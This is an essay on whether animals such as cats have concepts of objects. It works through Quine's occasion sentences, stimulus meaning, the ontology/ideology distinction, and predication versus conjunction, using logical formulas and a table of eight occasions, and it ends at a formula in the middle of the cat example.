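# Whether an Animal's Discriminations Amount to Concepts of Objects: Quine's Occasion Sentences and the Dispute over Ontology Without Language

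## What is in dispute when a cat reacts to a mouse

A house cat stalks mice, runs indoors from the rain and looks for a warm spot when the air turns cold. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much this behaviour reveals. On one view, the cat takes the world to contain separate, lasting things, including mice, much as people do. On a rival view, it only responds to features of its surroundings that come and go, and a mouse is no more a thing to the cat than a shower of rain is. This dispute in the philosophy of mind and language owes its modern form largely to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that people learn to think of the world as containing objects as they learn certain parts of their grammar. Developmental psychologists have since explored his questions in experiments with infants, and researchers in animal behaviour ask similar questions about apes and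 dogs.

Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) was a logician and philosopher who taught at Harvard from 1936 to 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that philosophy has no vantage point outside science and must meet the same standards of evidence. Several observers must be able to check such evidence together, so he studied minds through behaviour, especially speech.

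This did not lead Quine to deny inner states. In *Science and Sensibilia*, a set of lectures at Stanford, Quine (1980) compared a mental state to solubility in water. People could recognise a soluble lump by dropping it in water long before anyone understood its microscopic structure, and the dissolving was a sign of that structure. Behaviour, he thought, is likewise an outward sign of a state of the nerves. He was suspicious of supposed mental states that had no such sign. He doubted, for example, whether anything in their conduct or nerves distinguishes people who believe that the author of the *Iliad* was blind from people who do not. By the same standard, if a cat takes there to be mice, something in its behaviour or nerves should show it.

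### Why a mouse seems different from rain

People are strongly inclined to say that a cat reacting to a mouse has recognised an object. Hardly anyone would say the same of a cat running from rain or cold, since these are weather.

Part of the dispute comes from grammar. English speakers count mice and can ask whether a mouse is the same one they saw yesterday, but they do not count rain, and the "it" in "It's raining" stands for nothing. An observer who reports that the cat saw a mouse has therefore already introduced ideas of number and sameness, whatever the cat made of the event. Grabarczyk (2013), in *Do Animals See Objects?*, treats this as a reason to distrust such reports, because the words people choose to describe behaviour fix the categories in advance and make any other description sound contrived.

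A mouse is a body, which Quine (1995) described in *From Stimulus to Science* as something that typically stands out from its background in colour and movement, is fairly compact, and resists pressure. The colour of the evening sky and the feel of a cool breeze are not like that. Quine held that people first took bodies as objects and modelled all their later objects on them.

A mouse is a good example of a body, and cats are clearly sensitive to compactness and motion, but this is still sensitivity to features. "Small, dark, moving and solid under the paw" is a more complex condition than "wet", but the cat could register both in the same way, as present now and absent a moment later. Quine thought that young children begin like this. Adults hear a small child's "Dog!" as a word for a thing, but in Quine's account the child at first uses it like "It's raining", as something to say in certain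 circumstances.

### Discriminating, having a concept, taking there to be objects

Three claims about the cat are easy to confuse: that it discriminates mice from other things, that it has a concept of a mouse, and that it takes mice to exist as distinct things that persist.

A discrimination is a reliable difference in behaviour between one range of stimulation and another. Quine recommended a simple test for "men and other animals" alike. The experimenter rewards the animal for responding to one stimulus, penalises it for giving the same response to another, and then presents a third. If the animal responds to the third, that stimulus is more like the first than the second by the animal's own standards. Those standards need not follow the image on the retina. Quine noted that an animal responds in much the same way to glimpses of its prey from different angles, although the images differ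 grossly in shape and size. So discriminating mice is fairly impressive, and nobody in the dispute denies that cats do it. But the test works just as well for rain and cold. A trainer could use it to find out whether an animal treats drizzle as more like a downpour or more like dry air. A cat's success with mice therefore wouldn't show that it picks out the mouse as a thing.

The result also does not show that "mouse" is the right name for what the cat responds to. Grabarczyk discusses the frog, which snaps at flies, other insects and some small lifeless objects. The animal's behaviour determines the range of things it responds to, which a human observer then labels.

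Having a concept of mouse takes more than telling mice from other things, though philosophers disagree about how much more. A thermostat discriminates warm from cold, but few people would say it has a concept of warmth. On most accounts, a creature with a concept of mouse can think of something *as* a mouse, and can be wrong about it. But a concept need not be a concept of an object. People have concepts of rain, thunder and cold, and someone can have a concept of rain without needing to ask how many rains fell this week or whether today's rain is the same one that fell on Monday. A cat could conceivably have a similar concept of mouse, thinking something like "mouse around here" but never "that mouse" or "another mouse".

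A further claim is that the cat takes there to be mice. Suppose a mouse runs behind the stove, and a minute later a mouse comes out on the other side. An observer can ask whether it is the same mouse or a second one that looks just like it, and the question has an answer even if nobody ever learns it. Taking there to be mice, in the sense at issue, means that this question makes sense for the cat, so that one mouse differs from two, and the same mouse again differs from a new one. If the cat merely finds that there is more mouse after a pause, as there is more rain after a lull, then it discriminates mice and perhaps has a concept of mouse, but it does not take there to be mice.

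This last claim does not depend on the cat's having a concept of mouse, either. A cat that watches a lump travel under a rug might follow it as a single thing without any idea what sort of thing it is. A cat's ability to sort mice from leaves is evidence about its concepts, but it may be no evidence about whether the cat picks out objects. Its ability to keep track of the lump may likewise be no evidence about its concepts.

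### Variables, quantifiers and Quine's test

Quine had an exact way of stating what it is to take there to be something, and he took it from logic. Consider the sentence "Something is a mouse and is in the kitchen." Logicians write it like this:

∃x (x is a mouse and x is in the kitchen)

The formula "∃x (x is a mouse and x is in the kitchen)" means "There is at least one thing *x* such that *x* is a mouse and *x* is in the kitchen." The letter *x* is a variable, which works like the pronoun "it" rather than naming a particular mouse. Its second occurrence shows that the mouse and the thing in the kitchen are the same thing. The sign ∃ is a quantifier meaning that at least one thing meets the condition that follows. Another quantifier, ∀, means that everything does, as in "∀x (if x is a mouse, then x has a tail)". The things a variable ranges over are its values.

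To find out which objects a theory requires, Quine proposed rewriting it in this notation and asking what must be among the values of its variables for the theory to be true. The sentence about the kitchen can be true only if at least one of those values is a mouse, so anyone who accepts it accepts that there are mice. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) stated the test in a slogan he had used for decades: "to be is to be the value of a variable". "It's raining" contains no variable, and a speaker can assert it without supposing that any object exists. Quine called it "ontologically innocent". A speaker who instead described the same weather as "There are drops of water and they are falling" would have to accept that there are drops.

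A theory can commit those who hold it to the existence of dogs without committing them to any particular dog. Gibson, in *Quine on Matters Ontological*, explains this with Quine's example of a theory that implies "There is an *x* such that *x* is a dog". The theory cannot be true of an empty universe, but it could be true of one with collies and no spaniels, or with spaniels and no collies.

Quine links words to things through variables, although names look like the more obvious link, partly because a name can be meaningful and name nothing. His *On What There Is* makes fun of an imaginary philosopher called Wyman, who grants that Pegasus does not exist but insists that Pegasus *is*. Another reason is that some things can't be named individually. Set theory shows that some irrational numbers cannot be specified in any notation, however rich, but a variable can range over those as easily as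 over the rest.

Quine concluded from this that a speaker could do without quantifiers in a universe with a fixed, finite stock of objects, each with a name. "Something is asleep" would become "Ann is asleep or Bob is asleep or Fido is asleep", and so on to the end of the list. With the variables gone, names no longer differ from other signs, and Gibson quotes Quine's conclusion that ontology is then "emphatically meaningless". Nunez (2023), in *Science and Sensibilia, by W. V. Quine*, picks out a remark from the Stanford lectures that the positing of objects becomes serious only where most of the objects have no names or where there are infinitely many. This standard would be very hard for an animal to meet. If a cat had a distinct cry for each of the five people in its household, the cries would not show, by Quine's reasoning, that the cat took there to be any people, let alone five.

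Critics objected that what there is depends on the facts and not on anybody's notation, and Quine agreed. His test identifies what people take to exist when they accept a theory, and they may be mistaken. A believer in ghosts, for example, has ghosts among the values of his variables. This limit does not matter for the cat, since everyone agrees that there are mice and the question is only whether the cat takes there to be any.

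A second, more damaging objection is that the test is for speakers of languages with something like pronouns and quantifiers, so it seems arbitrary to hold other creatures to it. Quine conceded much of this. He allowed that some human languages may be so unlike English that nothing in them translates tolerably as "there is". Crediting their speakers with any ontology, even an unknown one, would force on them a category that belongs to our own linguistic circle. Quine was writing about people, but the same reasoning should apply with greater force to a cat, which has no sentences to translate.

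Perhaps the cat has no objects in its world, or perhaps a test built for sentences doesn't work on cats and the question stays open. Grabarczyk separates two positions that writers on animals tend to blur. The stronger is that a creature without a sufficiently rich language has no ontology at all. The weaker is that nobody can know which categories such a creature uses, so nobody should favour any of them. He rests his case on the weaker position. This is the wiser choice, because the stronger one needs the extra premise that taking there to be objects is nothing more than what speakers do with pronouns and quantifiers. Anyone who thinks that eyes and brains can pick out objects without grammar will reject that premise.

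### The parties

The main parties disagree about that premise. Quine thinks that taking there to be objects depends on language, although he grants animals perceptions and expectations, and he allowed that a dog hunting for its lost ball might manage some small part of what people do. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who built on Quine's work, thinks that all thought depends on language. In a passage that Grabarczyk quotes, he wrote that a creature without the concept of an object lacks "even the rudiments of the framework of thought", however well it discriminates. The philosopher Tyler Burge and the developmental psychologist Susan Carey hold that perception already represents bodies before a child has any words. Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher who has written at length on animal minds, allows animals simple concepts that they can display in their behavior. Quine and Glock can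 both be right, since a cat might have a concept of mouse and still not take there to be mice. Davidson's view is incompatible with Glock's, and both Davidson's and Quine's views are incompatible with Burge and Carey's.

### Ontology and ideology

*Ontology and ideology* (Quine, 1951) distinguishes a theory's ontology from its ideology, which are easy to confuse. The ontology consists of the objects that must be among the values of the theory's variables for the theory to be true. The ideology, in a nonpolitical sense, consists of the ideas that people can express in the theory.

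A farmer's record that includes "Some mouse is in the barn" has at least one mouse in its ontology. Suppose the farmer could at first write only "*x* is a mouse" and "*x* is in the barn", and then adds "*x* is heavier than *y*". The record is still about the same mice and the same barn, and it doesn't need a new object called heaviness. Its ideology has grown, because the farmer can now say that one thing is heavier than another.

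Quine distinguished ontology from ideology in theories, which have both because their predicates apply to the values of their variables. A cat might have an ideology without an ontology. One can list the features it tells apart, such as mouse, rain and cold, and call the list its perceptual ideology, without supposing that the cat takes there to be objects that have those features. "Mouse" has the same status on this list as "rain". Anyone who believes that the cat takes there to be mice has to find something in its behaviour or perception that the list leaves out.

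## Describing a repertoire as occasion sentences

Any two scenes resemble each other in countless ways and differ in countless others, so an observer trying to list what a cat tells apart may instead list what people tell apart. Quine relied on his test with rewards and penalties to prevent this. Suppose an experimenter gives a cat fish for pressing a pedal when a live mouse appears behind glass, and a puff of air in the face for pressing it when a rolling ball appears. The experimenter then shows the cat a clockwork mouse. If the cat presses the pedal, the clockwork mouse is more like the live mouse than like the ball by the cat's standards.

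One trial of this kind compares three stimulations and gives no absolute measure of how alike any two of them are. Many trials with different triples would show which stimulations that cat treats as more alike than others. The cat would probably treat two slanted views of a square tile, which project different trapezoids onto the retina, as much more alike than the same two trapezoids drawn on paper and seen head on.

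A hungry cat and a well-fed cat may react differently to the same mouse, and so may one cat on two evenings. Quine therefore qualified his criterion. He said that two perceptions are alike to the degree that they make the same range of responses likely, and that an experimenter reveals the likeness by holding everything else constant.

The experimenter also has to decide when two responses are the same, and can only use human standards to do so. Quine saw no vicious circle here, because he was not defining similarity and because responses can be compared fairly objectively, either by the muscles the animal flexes or by the purpose the movement serves. These two standards can give different results. A cat that pounces on a mouse and then on a dead leaf uses much the same muscles, but the first pounce gets it food and the second may be play. Training the cat to press a pedal avoids most of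 this problem because the presses are much alike.

### Innate and learned standards

An animal that learns to press when it sees one mouse will also press when it sees another. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation. It depends on similarity, because no two sightings are identical. Quine concluded that some standards of similarity must be innate, because an animal without any could not begin to learn. He added that behaviourists are firmly committed to this, though people often think they are hostile to anything innate.

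Experience then changes the standards. A dog that has learned to salivate at the dinner bell responds to the bell as it would to the smell of meat, but it would be strange to call the bell and the smell similar. Quine borrowed a more neutral word, "proximity", from the psychologist Roger Shepard. He found no objective point where similarity ends and mere proximity begins, and he doubted that anyone needed one.

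This matters for the list of features, because the reward test measures proximity. If a cat has often heard scratching behind a wall just before a mouse appeared, it may come to respond to the scratching as it does to the mouse. An entry labelled "Mouse" would then cover a sound as well as a sight. The list also describes one cat at one time, and the test can change it, since rewards and penalties teach an animal to group things in new ways. An experimenter who wants to know how the cat already groups things should give most weight to its first response to the third stimulus, before any reward or penalty follows.

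### From similarity to stimulus meaning

An observer can ask human beings questions. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means something like "Rabbit", and checks the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. In this way the linguist collects the sentence's stimulus meaning.

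The definition takes some care. A speaker whose friend is out tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence reporting this, whatever happens to be in front of him. A list of everything he saw while assenting would be useless. Quine wanted the stimulations that *prompt* assent, and he identified them by a change of answer. For any one speaker, the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S contains a stimulation *s* whenever there is another stimulation, *s′*, with which this sequence would occur:

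1. The speaker undergoes *s′*, hears the question "S?" and dissents.
2. The speaker then undergoes *s*, hears "S?" again and assents.

The negative stimulus meaning comes from swapping "assents" and "dissents". The whole stimulus meaning is the two classes taken together as an ordered pair:

stimulus meaning of S = ⟨stimulations that prompt assent, stimulations that prompt dissent⟩

Neither class determines the other, because many stimulations prompt neither assent nor dissent. A glimpse of something brown in long grass, for example, might leave a speaker undecided about "Rabbit". Both classes are defined by how the speaker *would* respond, so they describe a disposition, and most of the stimulations in each class will never occur.

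Quine later explained that by a stimulation he meant the complete set of outward-facing sensory receptors that fire on an occasion, in their order of firing. Two stimulations that both prompt "Rabbit" may therefore have little in common overall. One may include birdsong and a cold wind, and the other a smell of cooking. But their effective cores are similar by the speaker's own standards, which the reward test reveals.

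A cat cannot say yes or no, but an experimenter could come fairly close to Quine's procedure by training it to use two pedals. Pressing one earns a reward if there has just been a mouse, and pressing the other earns a reward if there has not. A screen hides both pedals until the experimenter wants an answer, so raising it serves as the question "Mouse?". The experimenter has one advantage over the linguist, who must guess which native word means "yes", because training has already established what each pedal is for. The second pedal is important because ordinary behaviour gives an observer something like assent but very little that resembles dissent. A cat in the yard that fails to stalk may have noticed no mouse, or it may be full or afraid of a dog.

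The classes contain stimulations, not animals. Quine pointed out that a speaker would still assent to "Gavagai" if someone replaced the rabbit with a good enough counterfeit, and might not assent when shown a real rabbit in poor light. Similarly, when a cat stalks a clockwork mouse, the stimulation it receives belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of the cat's "Mouse", so on this account the cat has made no mistake. This is a serious limitation if having a concept of mouse involves being able to be wrong about whether something is a mouse.

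Late in life, Quine shifted his emphasis. *Quine's Responses* (Quine 2000) describes observation sentences as mostly reports on "the distal scene", meaning the surroundings that speaker and listener share, rather than on the firing of anyone's receptors. Davidson had long urged such a change. If "Mouse" reports on the scene, the cat that stalks a toy has made a mistake after all. But it doesn't follow that the cat takes there to be mice. While he still resisted Davidson's proposal, Quine had granted that he could locate the stimulus in the external world, among the rabbits, without assuming that the subject has any idea of objects. A theorist who names the cause of a response relies on the theorist's own view of what exists.

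### Why "Mouse" names nothing

The last step is to write each discrimination as a sentence. A cat that shelters from rain, seeks warmth when chilled and stalks mice gets the sentences "Rain", "Chill" and "Mouse". Quine allowed a single noun or adjective to stand as a sentence, with "Rain" short for "It's raining" and "Rabbit" for "It's a rabbit". The cat's sentences are all occasion sentences, true on some occasions and false on others.

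Quine treated sentences such as "Mouse" as wholes, although English readers see a noun there and expect it to stand for something. He held that when a child first learns such a sentence, any words in it are only syllables. A child who shouts "Train!" has not mentioned rain, even though "train" contains the syllable "rain". Similarly, the sound "mouse" can occur in a sentence that fits mouse-like situations without standing for a mouse. One can go back and find a reference in the word only after the child has used it in longer sentences that belong to a theory of the world.

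Quine used the philosopher Roderick Firth's term "the fallacy of conceptual retrojection" for the error of reading the later theory back into the earlier sentence. Descriptions of animals seem especially open to this error, since the person listing an animal's sentences already has the theory. To guard against it, Quine turned the noun into a verb, so that "Cat" becomes "It's catting", by analogy with "It's raining".

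Logic makes the difference exact. Logicians classify predicates by the number of places they have for objects:

- "*x* chases *y*" has two places, and is true or false of pairs of things.
- "*x* is a mouse" has one place, and is true or false of single things.
- "It's raining" has no places, and is simply true or false on the occasion.

Suppose M(*x*) means that *x* is a mouse, and M on its own is the whole sentence "Mouse". A speaker can go from M(*x*) to ∃*x* M(*x*), "there is at least one mouse", because the quantifier has a variable to govern. M has no variable, so writing ∃*x* in front of it adds nothing. Quine determines what people take to exist from the values of their variables, so by his test a list made up entirely of sentences like M contains no objects.

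"Mouse" can be true at nine o'clock and false at ten, so a critic might object that it has a hidden argument place for times. An observer can write M(*t*), "there is mouse at *t*", and quantify over moments, as a scientist who records the cat's behaviour probably will. But this puts moments among the scientist's objects. The cat only has to respond differently when the situation differs, which a thermometer also does without taking there to be times.

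Having no ontology is different from having an empty one, though the two are easy to confuse. A theory with variables could be true of an empty universe, and people who held it would be leaving open that nothing exists. The cat's three sentences have no bearing on whether anything exists.

### Three discriminations and eight occasions

Each of the three sentences can be true or false independently of the other two, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of occasion. The table lists them for an imaginary cat, with an example of each.

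| | Rain | Chill | Mouse | Example | Responses that compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Wet winter yard, mouse by the wall | shelter, seek warmth, stalk |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | Wet winter yard, nothing stirring | shelter, seek warmth |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | Summer shower, mouse by the wall | shelter, stalk |
| 4 | yes | no | no | Summer shower, nothing stirring | shelter |
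| 5 | no | yes | yes | Frosty barn, mouse in the straw | seek warmth, stalk |
| 6 | no | yes | no | Frosty barn, nothing stirring | seek warmth |
| 7 | no | no | yes | Warm kitchen, mouse near the stove | stalk |
| 8 | no | no | no | Warm kitchen, nothing stirring | none of the three |

If these are the cat's only discriminations, it does not distinguish between any two occasions in the same row. Row 7 covers a kitchen with one mouse and a kitchen with three, as well as the return of Tuesday's mouse and the appearance of a different mouse that looks the same. The observer can describe these differences, but they don't put the occasions in different rows.

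The three columns also have the same form. A reader who covered the headings and the right-hand side of the table could not tell which column was about an animal and which two were about the weather. If "Mouse" had a special connection with objects, it would have to show up in something other than the pattern of yes and no.

Such a table is hard to fill in from observation, because an animal may act on only one of the features it detects. A cat that spots a mouse during a shower may stalk it and get wet. An observer who recorded only what the cat did would enter "Mouse" and leave "Rain" blank, and after many such evenings might conclude that the cat never registers rain when there is a mouse about. Quine noticed the same problem in translation. Suppose a language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who volunteers a remark about a white rabbit will utter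 only one of them, so the linguist never hears two volunteered on the same occasion and must ask about all three to discover that their meanings overlap. With a cat, the experimenter would have to train a separate answer for each feature and then test it in every row.

Some rows may never occur. If rain and cold always occurred together in this cat's neighbourhood, the cat would encounter only rows 1, 2, 7 and 8. Its behaviour would then be consistent with its making just two discriminations, mouse and foul weather, and responding to foul weather by sheltering and seeking warmth. To credit it with "Rain" and "Chill" separately, an experimenter would have to expose it to warm rain or dry cold.

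The table also shows how many more conditions a repertoire might include. "Mouse and no rain", for example, is true in rows 5 and 7. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways of choosing a set of rows, so three sentences combined with "and", "or" and "not" can express 256 conditions. The cat can't necessarily respond to all of them. It may respond to mice and to rain but be unable to learn that a pedal gives a reward only when there is a mouse and no rain. An observer should add that condition to the list only if the cat can learn to respond to it.

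More columns are easy to add to the table, which affects how much the method can prove. A dog can tell its owner from other people, and Quine attributed this to a distinctive smell or some other trait rather than to recognition of an individual. The table can record this ability in one more column, "Owner". A cat that could tell a pair of mice from a single mouse at a glance could have a column "Mouse-pair", again with no part that refers to either mouse.

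It seems that an observer could list any discrimination within the present scene as an occasion sentence. Describing a cat this way is therefore not evidence that the cat lacks concepts of objects, since a person's ability to sort scenes would fit the format equally well. All sides can accept the list as a minimum. Its advantage, as Quine said of starting with sentences, is that it leaves open which objects, if any, the words are about. Those who think the cat takes there to be mice must find something that the list leaves out or can accommodate only clumsily, and their opponents must argue that there is no such thing.

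### Does the cat have an ideology?

Calling this list the cat's perceptual ideology stretches a term that Quine introduced for theories. His 1951 paper does not discuss animals, and "perceptual ideology" is only a label for applying his notion to them. A cat has no theory, no predicates with places for objects and no language, so a critic could fairly ask whether any of the original notion is left.

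Part of it does carry over. An idea in Quine's sense doesn't need a matching object, and the list for the cat relies on this.

Quine was uneasy about the word "idea" even for theories, and wondered how to do without mental entities called ideas. He suggested asking which sentences of one language can be translated into another. Two theories may both be about the real numbers, yet only one may be able to express "*x* is a whole number". That theory has an idea the other lacks, and logicians can prove such results without knowing what an idea is.

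The same comparison works for the table. A second cat might respond to mice and to sleet, which is rain and chill together, but not to rain or chill separately. An observer can define "Sleet" with the first cat's sentences as "Rain and Chill", which is true in rows 1 and 2, but cannot define "Rain" with the second cat's sentences. Row 4 has rain without chill and row 8 has neither, so "Sleet" and "Mouse" are false in both rows, and no combination of them can separate the two. "Rain" is true in row 4 and false in row 8. The first cat's list therefore has the richer ideology, in a sense that depends only on which situations each list can distinguish. This seems to be enough to give the word "ideology" a definite use.

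Quine remarked that a theory's ontology might count as implicit in its ideology, because a full account of what the quantifiers mean would include what their variables range over. A list of whole sentences, however, has no quantifiers, so it has no implicit ontology for a better interpreter to find. The cat's ideology is therefore much poorer than a theory's, and differs from it in kind as well as length. Quine's paper also mentions "absolute ideology", which includes the question of what primitive ideas people have as a basis for thinking. This is perhaps the closest the paper comes to a list of what an animal can perceive, though Quine was asking about people and left the notion undeveloped.

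### Whose sentences are they?

Quine reserved the term "observation sentence" for occasion sentences on which all competent speakers agree at once. A cat shares no language with anyone, so its discriminations cannot fully meet this condition, though they might meet part of it.

George (2000), in *Quine and Observation*, notes that Quine repeatedly returned to the definition of an observation sentence. In 1981, as Quine later recounted, he tried defining it for one speaker at a time. A sentence was observational for someone who, having once assented to it, would assent again whenever the same total set of receptors fired, and likewise for dissent. It was observational for a community if it was observational for each member. The philosopher Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that a sentence could meet this condition even if members disagreed about the same situation. Quine realised that one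 of his own earlier examples, the angler's sentence "I just felt a nibble", had this problem. Each angler assents or dissents according to his own sensations, which the other people in the boat do not share. Quine then added the requirement that speakers agree when they witness the occasion.

A cat with two pedals could at least roughly satisfy the 1981 version if its presses count as assent and dissent. Its "Chill" would be rather like the angler's nibble, reliably tied to one individual's stimulation. The cat could not satisfy the later requirement, which involves other speakers.

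In *From Stimulus to Science*, Quine wrote about apes that have one call for a lion or leopard, another for an eagle and perhaps another for fruit trees. Each member of the troop tends to give a call in a certain range of similar situations and to act suitably on hearing it. This requires that situations that are alike for one ape are usually alike for the others, although no two apes share any receptors. Quine credited natural selection with this harmony. He described human observation sentences as the counterparts of such cries, but the two may still differ in important ways. An eagle call that sends the troop into cover could be a report about an eagle or an order to hide, and an observer who writes it down as "Eagle" has chosen to treat it as a report.

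The sentence is most sensibly attributed to the person describing the cat. Quine said much the same about beliefs. A cat can believe "A mouse is in there", he wrote, but the language is that of the person who ascribes the belief and imagines being in the cat's position. He did not credit the cat with command of any language. George argues that imagining oneself into another mind means treating that mind as rational to some extent, so Quine must have thought that some forms of rationality require no language.

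The cat's behaviour determines which situations go under each sentence, as with the frog that snaps at more than flies, and the observer's label may fit those situations badly. Quine explained the harmony of standards among apes of one troop by their common ancestry and environment. A cat shares less of both with the person writing the list, so there is less reason to expect a neat fit. An English word will often be only the nearest available description of what the cat responds to.

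### Strawson's features

Most English sentences have a subject, which picks something out, and a predicate, which describes it. Han explains that assertions can take other forms. A speaker who says "It is raining here" reports that a general feature is present at a place, without picking out an individual that has it. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson called such sentences feature-placing. Quine borrowed the phrase for the stage at which a young child repeatedly encounters a ball much as the child encounters sunshine or cool air, and cannot yet ask whether this is the same ball or another one like it.

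Strawson's sentences combine a feature with a "here" or "there", whereas Quine's one-word sentences apply to the whole occasion. Strawson's version may suit the cat better, because a mouse, unlike rain, is in a particular place, and a cat that notices it also jumps in the right direction. Quine could reply that the direction is part of the stimulation. In *Word and Object* he counted the entire pattern of light reaching the eye, so a rabbit in the centre of view and a rabbit at the edge give two different patterns. An observer could then list "Mouse-left" and "Mouse-right" as separate sentences. This works, but the list would be much longer and would not show that both sentences concern mice.

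Quine and Strawson agree that such responses are only a beginning. Strawson's review of Quine's *Theories and Things* in the London Review of Books summarizes Quine's account of language learning, which starts with the conditioning of single words to stimulations. Strawson wrote that this does not by itself bring the child to refer to distinct objects, although learning words like "dog" helps. He also wrote that Quine picks out the parts of a complicated phenomenon that he can explain clearly and, contrary to a common misreading, does not claim that there is nothing more to it. A list of three sentences for a cat is also best read as a partial description.

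Quine and Strawson differ over what the next step is. Quine looked for pronouns and variables. Strawson imagined people playing a naming game, in which they call out "cat" when there is cat about. A player could say "more cat" when a second animal walks in and "cat again" when one returns after an absence, much as people say "more snow" and "snow again". Strawson thought players have the idea of particular cats once they divide "cat again" into "another cat" and "the same cat again". Like Quine, he described this step in terms of words, but making the division does not obviously require pronouns or quantifiers, so an animal might make it and still fail Quine's test.

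## What must be added before there are objects

A list of whole sentences such as "Rain" and "Mouse" does not commit anyone to the existence of objects. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine described a series of steps from such sentences to talk of things, starting with two ways of joining observation sentences and ending with pronouns and the variables that replace them in logic. He was describing how children learn to speak and how scientists test theories, so every step involves language. But most of the steps have some counterpart in behaviour, and an animal without language might take several of them.

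### "Pebble, and blue" and "blue pebble"

"Pebble, and blue" is true if a pebble and something blue are both in view, even if they are a white pebble and a blue flower. "Blue pebble" is true only if the blue covers the pebble, though the blue may also extend further, as it does when a blue pebble lies on a blue cloth. Quine called the first, looser way of joining the terms conjunction and the second predication.

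Conjunction requires very little of an animal. A cat that learns to press a pedal only when there is both a mouse and rain is responding to a conjunction, and it need not register where either is. For predication, an animal has to register that features are in the same place. If a cat finds fresh fish in one dish and sour milk in another, "Fish, and sour" is true of the meal, but "Sour fish" is false. A cat that eats this fish but refuses sour fish is sensitive to the difference.

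Four features show the difference more fully. Imagine an animal that looks out at two yards. In one there is a white cat and a black dog, and in the other a black cat and a white dog. Let W, B, C and D be the whole sentences "White", "Black", "Cat" and "Dog", and let ∧ mean "and". This is true of both yards:

W ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D

Adding "or" and "not" does not help, because two scenes that agree on all four sentences also agree on everything that "and", "or" and "not" can build from them. The difference between the yards appears only when the sentences become predicates with places for objects:

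- White cat, black dog: ∃x (C(x) ∧ W(x)) ∧ ∃y (D(y) ∧ B(y))
- Black cat, white dog: ∃x (C(x) ∧ B(x)) ∧ ∃y (D(y) ∧ W(y))

The repeated letters do the work here. If each feature had a quantifier and a letter to itself, the result would be:

∃x C(x) ∧ ∃y D(y) ∧ ∃z W(z) ∧ ∃u B(u)

This means only that something is a cat, something is a dog, something is white and something is black, which is true of both yards. A speaker who accepted it would be committed to objects by Quine's test but still could not express how the yards differ. To do that, the speaker needs not only a quantifier but also a way to attribute two features to the same thing.

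An observer who wants to keep to whole sentences can easily avoid this problem by adding "White-cat" to the list as a single sentence with no parts, which is true of only one yard. Quine agreed that a person could in principle learn even a complicated sentence of this sort directly if the situation came up often enough, but he objected that there are endlessly many such sentences and most of the situations hardly ever occur. Ten colours, ten kinds of animal and ten postures give a thousand combinations, but only thirty features to learn. A creature that copes with combinations it has never met must be building them from parts.

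An experimenter could train an animal on some pairings of colour and shape and test it on others. Success with the new pairings would be evidence of binding, the ability to represent which features belong together. Researchers also look for binding in neural networks.

Binding is still not enough for objects, because features of the weather can coincide too. A cat might well seek shelter from a cold wind but not from a warm wind blowing over cold ground, and nobody would conclude that it thinks there are winds it could count. An observer could also describe the two yards by assigning features to places, with white and cat here and black and dog there, much as Strawson's feature-placing sentences do. In *From Stimulus to Science*, Quine similarly regarded the phrase "black dog" as a step towards thinking there are bodies, since it marks the compact clustering of qualities that bodies typically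 have, but he held that a child who has got this far does not yet think there are any.

### Free and focal expectations

Quine next joined two observation sentences into a generality of the form "Whenever this, that", such as "When the sun comes up, the birds sing". He called this an observation categorical. A single sunrise without birdsong refutes the example, but no number of confirming cases can prove it. Quine meant "whenever" to express a bare expectation, more basic than any talk of things, and not to introduce times as objects.

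Quine called the sentence about the birds a *free* categorical, because it makes no difference where in the scene the birds are. He contrasted it with "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water." Here a speaker cannot replace "it" with "a willow", because both features have to belong to the same tree, and one willow might stand upright at the edge while another leaned over from further back. He called generalities like this *focal*. They generalise on a predication, whereas free categoricals do so on a conjunction.

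Animals certainly have expectations, and some of them could be focal. If a cat has learned to expect a bite after a growl and its expectation is free, a growl anywhere in the yard leads it to expect a bite from anywhere, so it should be equally wary of every dog there. If its expectation is focal, it will keep away from the dog that growled and may walk past a quiet one. It would be surprising if cats could not do this. But they have no way of passing the expectation on. Quine thought the great advantage of putting expectations into words was that a listener can benefit from the experience of someone long dead.

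An experimenter could easily miss the difference between the two kinds of expectation. Quine pointed out that a child first learns "Raven" when a raven is the most noticeable thing in view, and "Black" when something black is. In those scenes the free and focal versions of "Whenever there is a raven, it is black" are fulfilled together, and the child can only gradually discover that they differ. The same goes for an animal that sees one thing at a time in a bare room. An experimenter has to show it at least two things at once to find out whether it connects features with each other or only with the scene.

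Quine was at his most generous about focal categoricals. He said that this was where he saw bodies appear, as "ideal nodes at the foci of intersecting observation sentences", and he called it the root of reification, the step to taking there to be objects. But he also held that such a sentence can be read in two ways. As a whole, it expresses an expectation and refers to nothing. Read word by word, by someone who already has a theory of the world, "Ravens are black" becomes a statement about everything there is:

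∀x (x is a raven → x is black)

The arrow means "if … then". Quine seems to have found it hard to state how he was combining reification with observation. His Italian translator, Michele Leonelli, wrote to say that the new blend had given him a kind of mental cramp. After two letters Quine began to feel it too, and he rewrote much of the first two chapters.

The word-by-word reading is reasonable for a child, who will later use "raven" and "black" in other sentences and can then apply that reading in retrospect. A cat never acquires the later theory, so an observer who reads its wariness of growling dogs as a belief about all dogs has supplied the variable. The cat's behaviour fits that reading, but it fits equally well with expecting a bite from wherever the growl came from.

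### A cat of the moment

The example Quine used most often to explain what objects are for concerns a cat:

A white cat is facing a dog and bristling.

Four observation sentences lie behind it, which he wrote as "It's catting", "White", "Dog-facing" and "Bristling". A mere conjunction of the four is too weak. Suppose that a white cat dozes with its back to a dog while a tabby faces the dog and bristles. All four sentences are true, but no white cat is doing any bristling. The remedy Quine proposed was to attach all four features to one variable:

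∃x (x is a cat ∧ x is white ∧ x is facing a dog ∧ x is bristling)

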